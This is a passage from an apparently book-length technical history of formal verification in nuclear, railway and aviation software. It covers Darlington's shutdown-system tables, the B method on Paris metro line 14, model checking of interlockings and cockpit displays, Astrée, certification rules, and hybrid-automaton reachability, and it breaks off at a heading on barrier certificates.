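| Signal x | Tripped on the previous cycle? | Required result | Result of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
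| x < 2745 | Yes or no | Trip | Trip |
| 2745 ≤ x ≤ 2795 | Yes | Trip | No trip |
| 2745 ≤ x ≤ 2795 | No | No trip | No trip |
| x > 2795 | Yes or no | No trip | No trip |

These four rows pass both checks. If the engineer had typed < instead of ≤ in the middle rows, 2745 and 2795 would match no row. With 4,096 possible signal values, a random test would hit one of those two about once in 2,000 attempts, but the completeness check finds them at once. If the last row began at 2795 instead of just above it, an already tripped channel with a signal of 2795 would match two rows with opposite results, and the disjointness check would fail.

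Comparing the last two columns shows that the program in the second row is faulty. Nuclear engineers have to judge whether 2745 is the right limit. They found the original 1989 tables almost unreadable because a single cell combined conditions on five signals in dense symbols. Later versions put the conditions in rows instead of columns, dropped most of the symbols and used phrases such as "setpoint is requested", each defined exactly elsewhere in the document.

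### The licence and the bill

The inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989, and the inspections of both systems were finished by February 1990. The board then licensed the station for full power, but wrote that the software, "while acceptable for the present, is unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. Reviewers were satisfied that the existing program was safe, but any change might have forced them to repeat the whole inspection.

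The software was small. By the usual counts, one system had about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN, the other had 13,000 lines of Pascal, and the two together had 6,000 lines of assembly code. Most of the first system's text was comments, and only about 2,500 lines were executable. According to Craigen and colleagues, the specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system. In a later talk, *Parnas Tables*, Bill Kelly, who worked on the verification, recalled 24 two-inch binders. One FORTRAN routine he gave as an example had 34 executable lines and needed about 21 pages of tables.

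Estimates of the cost are rough and differ even more. Craigen and colleagues report that verification took 35 person-years and cost C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly gives more than $18 million, apparently by assuming that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That would be about 187,000 hours, compared with roughly 70,000 in 35 person-years.

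The delay probably cost more than either. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save it C$1 million, but each month without a licence cost it C$20 million in interest. The software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, though vibration and faulty bearings were also holding up the station.

### The redesign

During the 1990s Ontario Hydro and AECL rewrote the software to make it easier to verify. They split the single large comparison of code with requirements into two smaller ones, checking the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. The new program for the first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines, including comments.

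Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, explain what the design check had to prove:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN.

REQ is the required relation between physical quantities and the system's responses. On the right-hand side, IN converts physical quantities into numbers the software can read, SOF is the software's calculation, and OUT converts its results into physical outputs. For example, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin becomes 3.4 volts at the sensor and 2785 in the computer, which the software converts back into 500 kelvin. The two sides therefore agree only within a tolerance.

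The engineers divided this equation into more than 200 blocks, each pairing a small part of the design with the matching requirement. Custom software extracted the tables from word-processor files and turned them into theorems for SRI's prover PVS. The engineers proved about 70% of the blocks with PVS. They argued the rest by hand, because those blocks depended on timing or on the order in which the program ran its tasks.

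The developers also repeated by hand everything they had proved with PVS. Regulators generally do not accept a tool's results as the only evidence unless the tool meets the same standard as the system it checks, and PVS did not. But PVS could rerun its proofs overnight after any change and list the ones that failed, which made later modifications much easier to review. The regulator then examined a sample of the finished work that the developers could not predict.

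The mathematical requirements still left room for disagreement. They set timing tolerances for the system's inputs and outputs but not for some of the calculations in between. One group concluded that those calculations could take any amount of time, and another that they had no tolerance at all. The designers produced something quite different from what the verifiers expected, and each side defended itself by citing the exact wording.

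### Did the verification make Darlington safer?

Kelly concludes that spending more than $30 million produced "no increase in safety". He objects that the work focused on matching the requirements instead of meeting the reactor's safety objectives, and that it ignored "real issues", namely the operating-system kernel, the compiler, timing and the choice of arithmetic.

The evidence on safety is disputed. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the inspection had found a major coding error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements tables, recalled no major discrepancies, and Kelly lists the claim of a safety-related coding error under the heading "Misconceptions - Issues". Craigen and colleagues conclude that programmers did change the code in a few places where safety was at stake. If so, the claim of "no increase" is too strong, but nobody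 has measured how much risk those changes removed. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher hired by Ontario Hydro, instead traced hypothetical accidents back through the code. She found no error that could cause one, but her analysis led to 42 changes.

Wassyng and colleagues reply that people should judge the method by the redesign, since proving finished software correct is always harder than designing it for proof. They consider the later process a success, but all their evidence comes from a project in which Wassyng and Lawford took part, and they don't compare failure rates or costs. They concede part of Kelly's technical criticism. Their argument assumes that the compiler preserves the program's meaning, and Wassyng and Lawford call timing probably the most challenging issue. The 1989 teams did address timing in part, since they analysed interacting processes separately and found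 some timing problems while writing the tables.

The main benefit of the verification in 1990 was a licence. Ontario Hydro believed that its software had been good enough before the inspection, but it had no other way to convince the regulator. Kelly partly agrees, since he concludes that correctness "is not enough" and that engineers must also demonstrate it.

### Checking what the compiler produces

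The British reactor Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, raised the same problem on a larger scale. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare about 100,000 lines of finished protection software with its specifications. Engineers separately checked the compiler's output by comparing the contents of the plant's memory chips with the source code. Sizewell B also has a second protection system that does not use computers.

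A newer approach is to prove the compiler itself correct. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the nuclear company Framatome does this for its reactor protection systems. Engineers draw diagrams that connect ready-made blocks, such as adders, delays and switches. The diagrams then pass through three automatic steps:

1. A generator translates the diagram into the programming language C.
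2. A separate checker confirms that the C program has exactly the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs before any block that needs its result in the same cycle.
3. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning, produces the machine instructions.

The generator and the checker share no code, which makes a common fault less likely, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that such faults can still occur. CompCert also relies on some unproved code, including the part that turns large memory copies into machine instructions. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of that part with a proved step. This and a change to the generator made the routines that bring in signals 1.9 times faster on average, in measurements on 82 processors. Framatome has not yet added these improvements to its product.

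O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, note that formal methods usually require rare and often expensive skills. Plant engineers using Framatome's tools do not need these skills, because experts did the proof in advance. Berard and Kreckel do not expect the proof to replace testing of the complete system. They see more value in using it for small, later changes to a diagram. Darlington's first program had failed to satisfy its regulator on changes of this kind. The compiler proof covers a program's results but not its speed, so engineers still have to establish by other means that the program meets its deadlines.

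### Model checking in Finland

A correct translation also carries over any mistake in the diagram. Since 2008 the Finnish research centre VTT has used model checking to look for such mistakes. Its analysts translate the diagrams into a model and write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this output is never on unless that input was on earlier".

*Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports 66 confirmed design problems by 2020 in work on Olkiluoto 3, the two Loviisa reactors and the planned Hanhikivi 1. Many of these designs had already gone through other checks. The categories below can overlap.

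| Feature of the problem | Number of problems | Share of the 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment could activate when it should not | 22 | 33% |
| The problem depended on millisecond-scale timing | 20 | 30% |
| An improper or badly timed operator action was a main cause | 18 | 27% |
| Several systems interacted to cause it | 8 | 12% |
| An output could freeze permanently | 5 | 8% |

One example, simplified to conceal its origin, involves logic that chooses between a high and a low temperature setting. After an event, an operator should be able to restore the low setting once the temperature is back to normal. The model checker found that if the operator pressed reset while the temperature was still high, the logic later cleared an internal signal it needed to restore the low setting. The high setting then stayed on until the temperature had fallen much further. The original model had 56 blocks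 and about 6.6 × 10¹³ reachable states, yet each check took between 5 and 15 seconds.

*Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes another case, in which the logic should let staff disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time for testing or maintenance. The model checker found that all three could be disconnected at once.

VTT judged that the possible effects of the 66 problems ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Finland's nuclear regulator considers the method very effective at finding faults that tests may miss, and says even harmless faults can show how carefully a supplier works. At Loviisa, the findings led to changes in the reactor trip and power control systems. The figures do not show how many of the problems would have been caught by later tests, or whether any would have caused an accident.

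Most of VTT's models assumed that the hardware worked perfectly, because earlier attempts to include failures had made the models too large. Considering one failure at a time and exploiting the similarity of redundant channels later removed most of the extra computation. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports that more than a hundred design problems were found in nuclear and railway projects, some of them in logic that analysts had thought too complex to check. VTT has since worked on an older pair of reactors, Olkiluoto 1 and 2. *Formal Safety Assessment Methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP I&C Renewal Project DIMA* (Pakonen, Tuominen and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of formal methods in replacing those reactors' control systems.

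### A demonstration for the US regulator

American plant operators have long complained that reviews of digital protection systems are slow, expensive and unpredictable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid the software company Galois to test whether engineers could produce the evidence for these reviews as they designed the system, instead of reconstructing it afterwards as at Darlington. Galois built a small demonstration reactor trip system and presented it to the NRC in October 2022.

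Galois' *HARDENS*, the project's public repository, contains the chain of evidence. Engineers wrote the requirements in a formal notation and checked them for consistency and completeness. They then built an executable model of the whole system and tested or proved that it met those requirements. For a few critical components, they generated C code and circuit descriptions from the model. They also wrote some components by hand and proved that the handwritten and generated versions both matched the model. A separate proof compared the processor's design with the definition of its instruction set.

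This work covered lower levels of the system than the Darlington work, which had assumed that the processor and compiler worked correctly. But the two versions of a component share the model, so a mistake in it would affect both. HARDENS was also only a demonstrator, and Galois was still moving the software onto the intended hardware when it wrote the repository's summary.

In *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024) explain why the NRC is interested in this approach. They expect it to work for reactor protection because the trip logic is simple, and they hope it will provide the necessary assurance sooner and more cheaply. Another research team organized the HARDENS evidence into a structured safety argument and found gaps, mostly in supporting material, which the NRC has funded research to fill. Birla and colleagues also warn that the usual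 techniques for identifying hazards depend heavily on the analyst's skill and cannot guarantee a complete list, so the requirements may omit a hazard too.

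## Railways and aircraft software, from the 1980s to certification rules

Reactor shutdown programs are small, and utilities try not to change them. Railway and aircraft manufacturers write larger programs and adapt them for each new line or aircraft. They could make proof routine only if repeating it for an adapted program took much less work than doing it the first time.

French railways began using formal methods in the late 1980s. The Paris transport operator RATP wanted to run 25% more trains on RER Line A, a busy suburban line, using SACEM, a computer system that supervises train speeds. According to Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, the software had 21,000 lines, 63% of them safety-critical, and validating the whole system took about 100 person-years. RATP and its suppliers asked the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial to help check the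 specification. His formal analysis uncovered major safety problems that other checks had missed, according to ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*. RATP then requested Abrial's technique, which he had developed into the B method, for its first driverless metro line.

### The B method in a small example

A development in B starts with a short abstract description that contains variables, an invariant and operations. Suppose a controller assigns sections of track to trains. Its only variable, *holds*, is a set of pairs, and the pair (t, s) means that train t holds section s. The invariant is that two trains never hold the same section:

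(t₁, s) ∈ holds ∧ (t₂, s) ∈ holds ⇒ t₁ = t₂.

The only operation handles a request by train t for section s. If no train holds s, it adds (t, s) to the set and returns "yes". Otherwise it changes nothing and returns "no".

The B tool generates the proof obligation that this operation preserves the invariant. Only a "yes" changes the set, so the proof must cover any two pairs in the new set that share a section. If both are old, the invariant already covers them. If both are new, they are the same pair. If one is old and one is new, some train already held s, which the operation has just ruled out. If the engineer had forgotten that check, the prover could not prove this last case.

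Next, the engineer refines the description towards code. A computer can store the same information in an array called *owner*, with one number per section and 0 for a free section. An extra invariant links the two versions: owner[s] = t exactly when (t, s) is in *holds*. In *Foundations of the B Method* the term for such a link is a "glueing invariant". The operation becomes:

if owner[s] = 0 then owner[s] := t; answer := yes, else answer := no.

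The new obligation is to prove that if the array matches the set and both versions handle the same request, they give the same answer and the array still matches the set afterwards. If the programmer had typed owner[s+1] = 0 by mistake, the code could grant an occupied section because the next one was free. The abstract version would refuse the same request, so the obligation would be impossible to prove.

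SRI had also used refinement on SIFT, but B's users prove each step as they write it instead of waiting for finished code. A real development has many refinement steps, and its last version contains only constructs that a translator can turn directly into a language such as Ada.

### Paris metro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998. Its developers used B for the safety-critical third of the software, which starts and stops the trains and opens and closes the doors. A driverless shuttle at Roissy airport followed in 2007. Woodcock and colleagues reproduce Abrial's figures for both:

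| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

By these figures, people guided about 2,250 proofs for line 14 and 1,440 for the shuttle, both at almost 315 a month. Proving the shuttle's software took less human effort because the tools handled more of the proving. Software also wrote much of the shuttle's model. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) attributes 118,000 of the model's roughly 184,000 lines to automatic refinement. The person-months in the table exclude the work of writing the models.

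Both projects relied on proof instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and tested the proved software only as part of the assembled system. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reports that after the proofs nobody found a bug in line 14's safety-critical software, which was still at version 1.0, either in later tests or in nearly nine years of service. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which makes the B tool, and the claim does not cover the other two-thirds of the software. Still, a program of 86,000 lines would ordinarily need many corrections in that time.

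Manufacturers then reused the approach. Alstom's URBALIS 400, a metro control system developed partly in B, now runs on more than 100 lines. Siemens adapted its line 14 work for New York's Canarsie line, where equipped and unequipped trains share the track. Siemens engineers had expected proof to be an extra burden but concluded that the whole development, including certification, cost less than a conventional one.

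### Real trains and track data

The invariant in the small example covers only the controller's records. If the controller frees a section while the last carriage is still in it, the records can satisfy the invariant while two trains collide. Abrial therefore extended B to whole systems, as Event-B. On URBALIS 400, engineers used Event-B to relate the real positions of trains to the protective zones the software calculates around them. The earlier proofs had shown that the code matched its specification, but not that the specified algorithm kept trains apart.

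ClearSy built platform-door controllers for three platforms on Paris line 13, where the trains could not communicate with the doors, so infrared, laser and radar sensors had to detect when a train had stopped and opened its own doors. The B model had 3,500 lines and about 1,000 proof obligations, 90% of which the tool proved automatically. The model assumed that the sensors worked normally. A separate team estimated how often outside disturbances would cause false readings, and ClearSy compared these estimates with experience during an eight-month trial. The controllers handled about 96,000 trains without an observed fault. Engineers had translated the model into the controller's graphical language without a qualified translation tool, so this project still needed unit tests.

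Configuration data needs checking too, because the same proved program runs on many lines, each with its own track layout and speed limits. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the San Juan metro, whose proved software relied on assumptions about the track network, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. The B prover ran out of memory on about 80 of the properties that Siemens needed to check, so the researchers turned to ProB, a model checker for B. In an early trial at Siemens, ProB found three errors that had been deliberately placed in the data and a real one that human reviewers had missed.

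Mistakes in configuration data can be dangerous. In December 2019 a French high-speed train crossed a switch at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h, because the signalling system displayed a permitted speed of 170 km/h. Investigators traced the error to the configuration data.

### Checking signalling logic automatically

Interlockings, the systems that set switches and signals, suit model checking because most of their variables are on or off. An interlocking must not show a green signal until it has locked every switch on the route and excluded conflicting trains. Researchers began checking interlockings automatically around 1990, but for years they could check only those of small stations because larger ones had too many possible states.

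Several techniques largely overcame this limit. A property often depends on only a small part of the station, so the tool can ignore the rest. Engineers can also divide a large network and check each part separately. A third technique, k-induction, avoids exploring all the states. It extends ordinary induction by assuming that the property held for several steps in a row.

Suppose that in each cycle an interlocking turns a signal green if it reserved that signal's route in the previous cycle. It then makes new reservations, but never for two conflicting routes at once. The property to prove is that conflicting signals A and B are never both green. Ordinary induction fails because it does not exclude a state that the program can never reach, in which both signals are red but both routes are reserved. This state satisfies the property, but the next one violates it.

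Two-step induction assumes two consecutive safe states. The program produced the second state from the first, so the second cannot contain conflicting reservations, and the two signals therefore cannot both be green in the third. A solver for logical formulas checks this step and confirms that the first two states after start-up are safe.

Signalling engineers supply track layouts and route tables in their usual form, and software generates the model and the properties, so the engineers do not have to write any of this logic. RATP tried such a system on line 3bis in 2009, alongside conventional tests, and then used it on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

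By 2026, operators and manufacturers including RATP, the French national railway SNCF, Alstom and Siemens routinely used model checking on interlockings. The European software standard EN 50128 strongly recommended formal methods mainly for the two most critical of its four safety levels. Its successor, EN 50716, extends the recommendation for formal proof to all four. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to help engineers draft formal requirements and suggest invariants. Engineers would still use provers and model checkers to decide what to accept.

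The economic evidence is weaker. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis, which estimated the benefits at five times the cost to infrastructure managers, with time saved by passengers as the largest benefit. They know of no published account of a failed project, but they suspect from abandoned pilots that some failed, so the published record probably makes success look more common than it was.

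### Proving a processor's microcode

The American avionics company Rockwell Collins first applied formal methods to hardware. Its AAMP5 processor carries out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode. An error in these steps could affect every program that uses the instruction. In 1993 and 1994, Rockwell Collins and SRI worked with NASA funding to verify part of this microcode using the theorem prover PVS.

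The engineers described the processor twice, once as a programmer sees it and once at the level of its internal registers. For an instruction I with microcode steps i₁ to iₙ, they had to prove

abs(iₙ(…i₁(m)…)) = I(abs(m)).

Here m is the processor's internal state, and abs translates it into the state a programmer sees. The equation means that running all the microcode steps and then translating the final state must give the same result as translating the initial state and then applying the instruction as the manual defines it. If an ADD instruction produced the right sum but also changed a visible register it should preserve, the two results would differ.

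In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller reports about 3,390 hours of work for eleven proved instructions, or 308 hours each. Writing the specification exposed two errors in the microcode. Rockwell Collins had also planted two subtle errors without telling SRI where they were, and the proofs revealed both but no others.

The company then repeated the exercise on the AAMP-FV, a processor that it designed but never manufactured. The work fell to about 38 hours per instruction. Engineers could reuse definitions and proof strategies from the first project, and the processor's own designers wrote the specifications, so no outside expert had to learn the design. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of experience, because the AAMP-FV had 80 instructions instead of 209 and no pipeline, so it did not overlap the execution of successive instructions. Woodcock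 and colleagues add that the old proof techniques failed on its more complex instructions, so the engineers had to devise new ones.

### Model checking cockpit displays

Modern airliners show flight information on several screens. In Rockwell Collins's ADGS-2100 display system, a program called the window manager controls what each screen shows. If a component fails, the window manager must get the most important information from another source and send it to a working screen. A typical requirement might be that at least one working screen always shows the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch and roll.

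The developers had drawn the logic in Simulink, a graphical language from which they also generated code. The diagrams contained 16,117 basic blocks in five parts, and the largest part had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. Software translated the diagrams for the model checker NuSMV, which can handle this many states because it represents sets of states as formulas. For example, the formula "screen 1 has failed" represents every state in which that is true, whatever the values of the other variables.

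The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. Translation at first needed much manual work but eventually took only minutes, and by the end the developers were checking their own properties after every change. These early versions still faced further review and testing, so the figure does not show how many of the errors would have reached an aircraft.

In a smaller study, two independent teams examined the logic for handling failed components in a Lockheed Martin drone, one using model checking and the other testing. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testers spent almost 50% more time and found none, though Miller acknowledges that their testing was not comprehensive. None of the 12 errors was in the two severity classes that can affect flight safety, and three concerned requirements that the developers had not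 yet implemented.

### SHOLIS: proof and testing on one project

The British SHOLIS project compared proof and testing on a complete program. SHOLIS advises naval crews whether helicopters can safely take off and land by comparing wind and other sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter. The British defence ministry's standard at the time required formal methods for such software. Praxis, an English software company, wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for proof.

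Most of the proofs about the specification were meant to show that each operation was possible, meaning that for every permitted state and input, at least one outcome satisfied the specification. If two overlapping cases required different outcomes, no such outcome existed and the proof failed. These proofs exposed 11 contradictions and 7 missing cases, among other faults.

For the code, the tool worked backwards from the required result. To prove that x is at most 10 after the statement x := x + 1, for example, it must show that x + 1 is at most 10 beforehand. This produced about 9,000 proof obligations. About 5,900 were for ruling out run-time errors, and the rest concerned function and safety. The tool proved about 6,800 of the 9,000 automatically.

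In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues compared how many faults each activity found per day of work. The specification proofs ranked first, followed by tests of the whole system. Code proof ranked above unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed faults. All the proof work took 7% of the project's 19 person-years.

The clearest comparison comes from work on the specification, which two teams had already reviewed. Some engineers proved its properties while others used it to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults and the test writers found 4. King and colleagues think the provers found more because writing a proof required them to understand exactly what each statement meant.

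The project had only 330 recorded faults, and nobody systematically compared how serious they were. Three of the four researchers worked for Praxis, which also owned SPARK. The specification proofs had an advantage because they were done early, when there were more faults left to find. Tests also found mistakes that the proofs could not. System tests often revealed mistakes in the original requirements, and unit tests caught errors in two critical calculations, where SPARK's proof rules did not model rounding precisely.

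### Airbus, CAVEAT and Astrée

Rounding was also a problem for model checkers. Rockwell Collins had to replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers when it analysed a drone program that calculates commands for six control surfaces. This made the analysis unsound, so the company found five design errors but could not prove that no others remained.

Airbus used two tools on such software. One was CAVEAT, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), which works backwards through C functions, much as the SPARK tools do for Ada. An engineer writes what a function must achieve, and CAVEAT tries to prove that the function achieves it for every input. Airbus used such proofs in place of some unit tests. Miller reports that CAVEAT proved properties of significant parts of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

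Astrée, from a team led by Patrick Cousot at the École normale supérieure in Paris, uses abstract interpretation to try to prove that a C program can never cause a run-time error, such as an overflow or an access outside an array. It doesn't need a specification of each function. The main difficulty is analysing a loop that runs for a whole flight.

Suppose a program smooths a control command. It starts with x = 0, and in every cycle it computes x := 0.5x + u, where the input u lies between −10 and 10. It then stores 100x as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. An interval analysis proceeds as follows:

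1. It follows the first few cycles. The range of x grows from 0 to ±10, ±15 and ±17.5. It keeps growing towards ±20, so following every cycle would take too long.
2. It guesses a wider range from a list of round numbers, for example ±100.
3. It checks the guess. If x lies within ±100, the next value lies within 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60 of zero, which is inside the guessed range. The range is therefore an invariant.
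4. It checks the stored number. The value of 100x stays within ±10,000, so it cannot overflow.

A guess of ±1,000 would also be an invariant, but it would cause a false alarm because 100,000 does not fit in 16 bits. For some programs no interval works. Many flight-control filters compute each output partly from the previous two, as in x := 1.5x₁ − 0.7x₂ + u. If both earlier values lie within ±M, interval arithmetic puts the next one within ±(2.2M + 10), which is always wider. The real output stays bounded because the two terms partly cancel. Astrée's designers therefore added elliptical regions that relate the two values, and made the analysis allow for every possible rounding error.

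The main test of the static analyser Astrée was the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, which had 132,000 lines of C. The initial version of the analyser gave about 1,200 false alarms. Refinements reduced the number to 11, and in November 2003 Astrée analysed the program in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC with no alarms. The team then extended it to the A380's flight-control software. With no alarms, engineers had nothing left to investigate by hand, but the result excluded only run-time errors, so a program that always moved the rudder the wrong way could still pass.

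### What certification rules let a proof replace

Aviation authorities judge software mainly by how engineers developed and checked it. The main guidance, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and sets objectives according to how serious a failure could be. Level A, the strictest, covers software whose failure could cause the loss of an aircraft. Developers must test the program against its requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

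DO-333, a supplement published at the same time, explains when a proof can provide this evidence. The notation must have a precise meaning, the method must be sound, and engineers must justify every assumption. If they rely on a tool's result to meet an objective, they must also qualify the tool by providing evidence that it is trustworthy for that use.

| Usual evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
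|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, design and source code | Yes, for the properties it covers |
| Tests of code against its detailed requirements | Yes, if engineers also show that the compiled program keeps the proved properties |
| Measurement of how much code the tests exercised | Yes, if other analyses show that the requirements are complete and the code does nothing unintended |
| Tests of the program on its intended computer | No |

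The tests in the last row are still required because they check the hardware, which a proof about code assumes works correctly. They can reveal a wrongly connected sensor or a processor that responds too slowly.

DO-333 permits proof but does not require it, and companies may hesitate to offer more than a regulator asks for. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, recall a meeting at NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, about using SPARK in a new system. NATS chose SPARK even though someone objected that the regulator might always expect formal proofs after receiving them once.

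### Designing programs for proof

The successful projects restricted their programs before trying to prove anything about them. SPARK excludes pointers, which let a program refer to the same data under several names, so a tool can always determine which variables a statement can change. It also excludes recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and largely prevents programs from requesting memory while they run, so engineers can calculate the most memory a program will need. The Airbus programs that Astrée analysed had similar restrictions, and repeated one cycle of reading inputs, calculating and sending commands. SHOLIS's engineers argued that every loop inside a cycle would end, and estimated the longest time each procedure could take.

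Keeping the critical part small saved more work. SHOLIS ran critical and less critical code on the same processor. The engineers traced how information moved between variables and showed that the less critical code could not wrongly change critical data, so they needed to prove correct function only for the critical part. They still had to rule out run-time errors in all the code, because a crash in any part could stop the whole program. Rockwell Collins sometimes separated numbers from logic in a similar way. A comparison such as "altitude is below 500 feet" can be made outside the model, which then receives only a yes or a no.

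These choices had drawbacks. One SHOLIS procedure needed a 315-line specification. A full specification for the main scheduler would have been at least ten times longer, so the engineers proved only selected safety properties of the scheduler. King and colleagues doubt that they could have achieved as much on a system spread across many computers. Some code that was easy to prove ran too slowly because it copied large blocks of data. The compiler also did not account for SPARK's restrictions. It once reserved memory for a large temporary variable at run time, and an engineer had to write a script to search the compiled code for other cases.

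## Proofs about physical motion, from the 1990s to aircraft collision avoidance

The proofs on Paris line 14, SHOLIS and the Airbus flight computers mostly covered what a program computes. They could not show where a train or an aircraft would go, because that also depends on mass, speed, brakes and weather, which do not appear in the code. A braking program can match its specification and still stop a car too late. To prove that a car stops in time or that two aircraft stay apart, engineers need a model that includes both the program and the motion it controls.

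### Hybrid automata

In the early 1990s, computer scientists introduced hybrid automata for this purpose. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", and real-valued variables, such as position and speed. While the automaton stays in one mode, the variables change continuously according to that mode's rules, which are often differential equations. When a stated condition holds, the automaton can jump to another mode, and the jump may give some variables new values.

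*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) uses a water tank as an example. The water level falls at between 2 and 4 centimetres per second when the valve is in one position, and rises at between 1 and 3 centimetres per second when it is in the other. The model does not fix the exact rate, so a proof about the model covers every rate in the range, including one that keeps varying.

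Most safety questions about such a model are reachability questions, which concern whether the automaton can get from a starting state to an unsafe one, such as an overflowing tank. A model checker for ordinary programs checks this by listing states, but a hybrid automaton has infinitely many.

### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can answer the reachability question for every hybrid automaton, because hybrid automata can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

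A program can carry out any computation with only two counters if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and check for zero. A hybrid automaton can store a count n as 1/2ⁿ, so it adds one to the count by halving the stored number. To halve a stored number x, the automaton starts two other variables at zero, one rising at rate 1 and the other at rate 2. When the faster variable reaches x, the slower one equals x/2.

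Henzinger and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable even for systems with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, a variable that can pause and resume. Earlier proofs had needed three stopwatches.

They also identified restricted classes for which an algorithm exists. In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1 and that a jump can reset. Rectangular automata, such as the tank, allow each variable's rate to vary within a fixed range. They remain decidable under two restrictions:

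- The automaton never compares two variables that have different ranges of rates.
- Whenever a variable's range of rates changes, the variable also gets a new value that does not depend on its old one.

The algorithm translates a rectangular automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1, essentially by tracking the lowest and highest value each variable could have. Its memory use grows polynomially with the size of the model, but its running time can grow exponentially.

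These restrictions suit computers whose clocks drift slightly, but they exclude most physical processes. When the tank's valve turns, the water level does not jump to a new value, so the tank violates the second restriction. So does a car that starts to brake, because its speed carries over from one mode to the next.

Undecidability does not prevent a proof about a particular car or tank. The argument for it also assumes unlimited precision, since storing a count of 60 in a water level would require controlling the level to about one part in 10¹⁸.

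### A car that must stop

Suppose a car at position x is moving at speed v towards an obstacle at position m, and its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second. It stops after v/b seconds, having travelled v²/(2b). It therefore stops in time if

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. The condition is also an invariant while the car brakes, because both sides fall at the rate 2bv, the left as the car slows and the right as it gets closer to the obstacle.

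A real controller does not react at once. Suppose it checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. If the controller decides just too early that braking is unnecessary, the following happens before the car stops:

1. During the next 0.1 seconds the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s.
2. From that speed it needs 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres to stop.

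The total is 42.8 metres. With A for the acceleration and ε for the time between checks, the controller may let the car accelerate only if

v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv) ≤ 2b(m − x).

Otherwise the vehicle must brake. A program that correctly implemented the simpler 40-metre rule could still let the vehicle hit the obstacle if it was moving at 20 m/s and was 41 metres away at the last check.

### Computing the reachable set

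One way to prove that the car stops in time is to compute its reachable set, which is all the states it can reach from given starting states. Tools usually compute an over-approximation of this set, as in abstract interpretation.

Suppose the car starts braking somewhere between 0 and 1 metre along the road, at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, and the obstacle is at 43 metres. A simple tool could calculate the car's motion in steps of half a second. During the first step the speed stays between 16.5 and 20 m/s, so the tool places the car between 0 + 0.5 × 16.5 = 8.25 metres and 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 metres at the end of the step. The true range is 8.875 to 10.375 metres. The excess accumulates, and after eight steps the computed limit on the car's position is 46 metres, which is a false alarm because the true limit is 41. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the computed limit is 42 metres, and the tool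 proves that the car is safe.

Smaller steps take more time, but the number of variables is usually a bigger problem. Suppose a tool divides the state space into a grid with 100 cells along each dimension and processes a million cells per second. Three variables give 10⁶ cells, which take one second. Six variables, enough for the position and velocity of one aircraft, give 10¹² cells, which take almost twelve days. Adding the aircraft's orientation and rotation makes twelve variables and 10²⁴ cells, which would take about 30 billion years.

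Modern tools avoid grids by storing a set as one geometric shape or formula. Many use zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that a computer can stretch, rotate and add quickly. Others use Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed bound on their error. Unlike boxes, both can record that two variables are related, for example that the cars furthest along the road are also the fastest.

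### Barrier certificates

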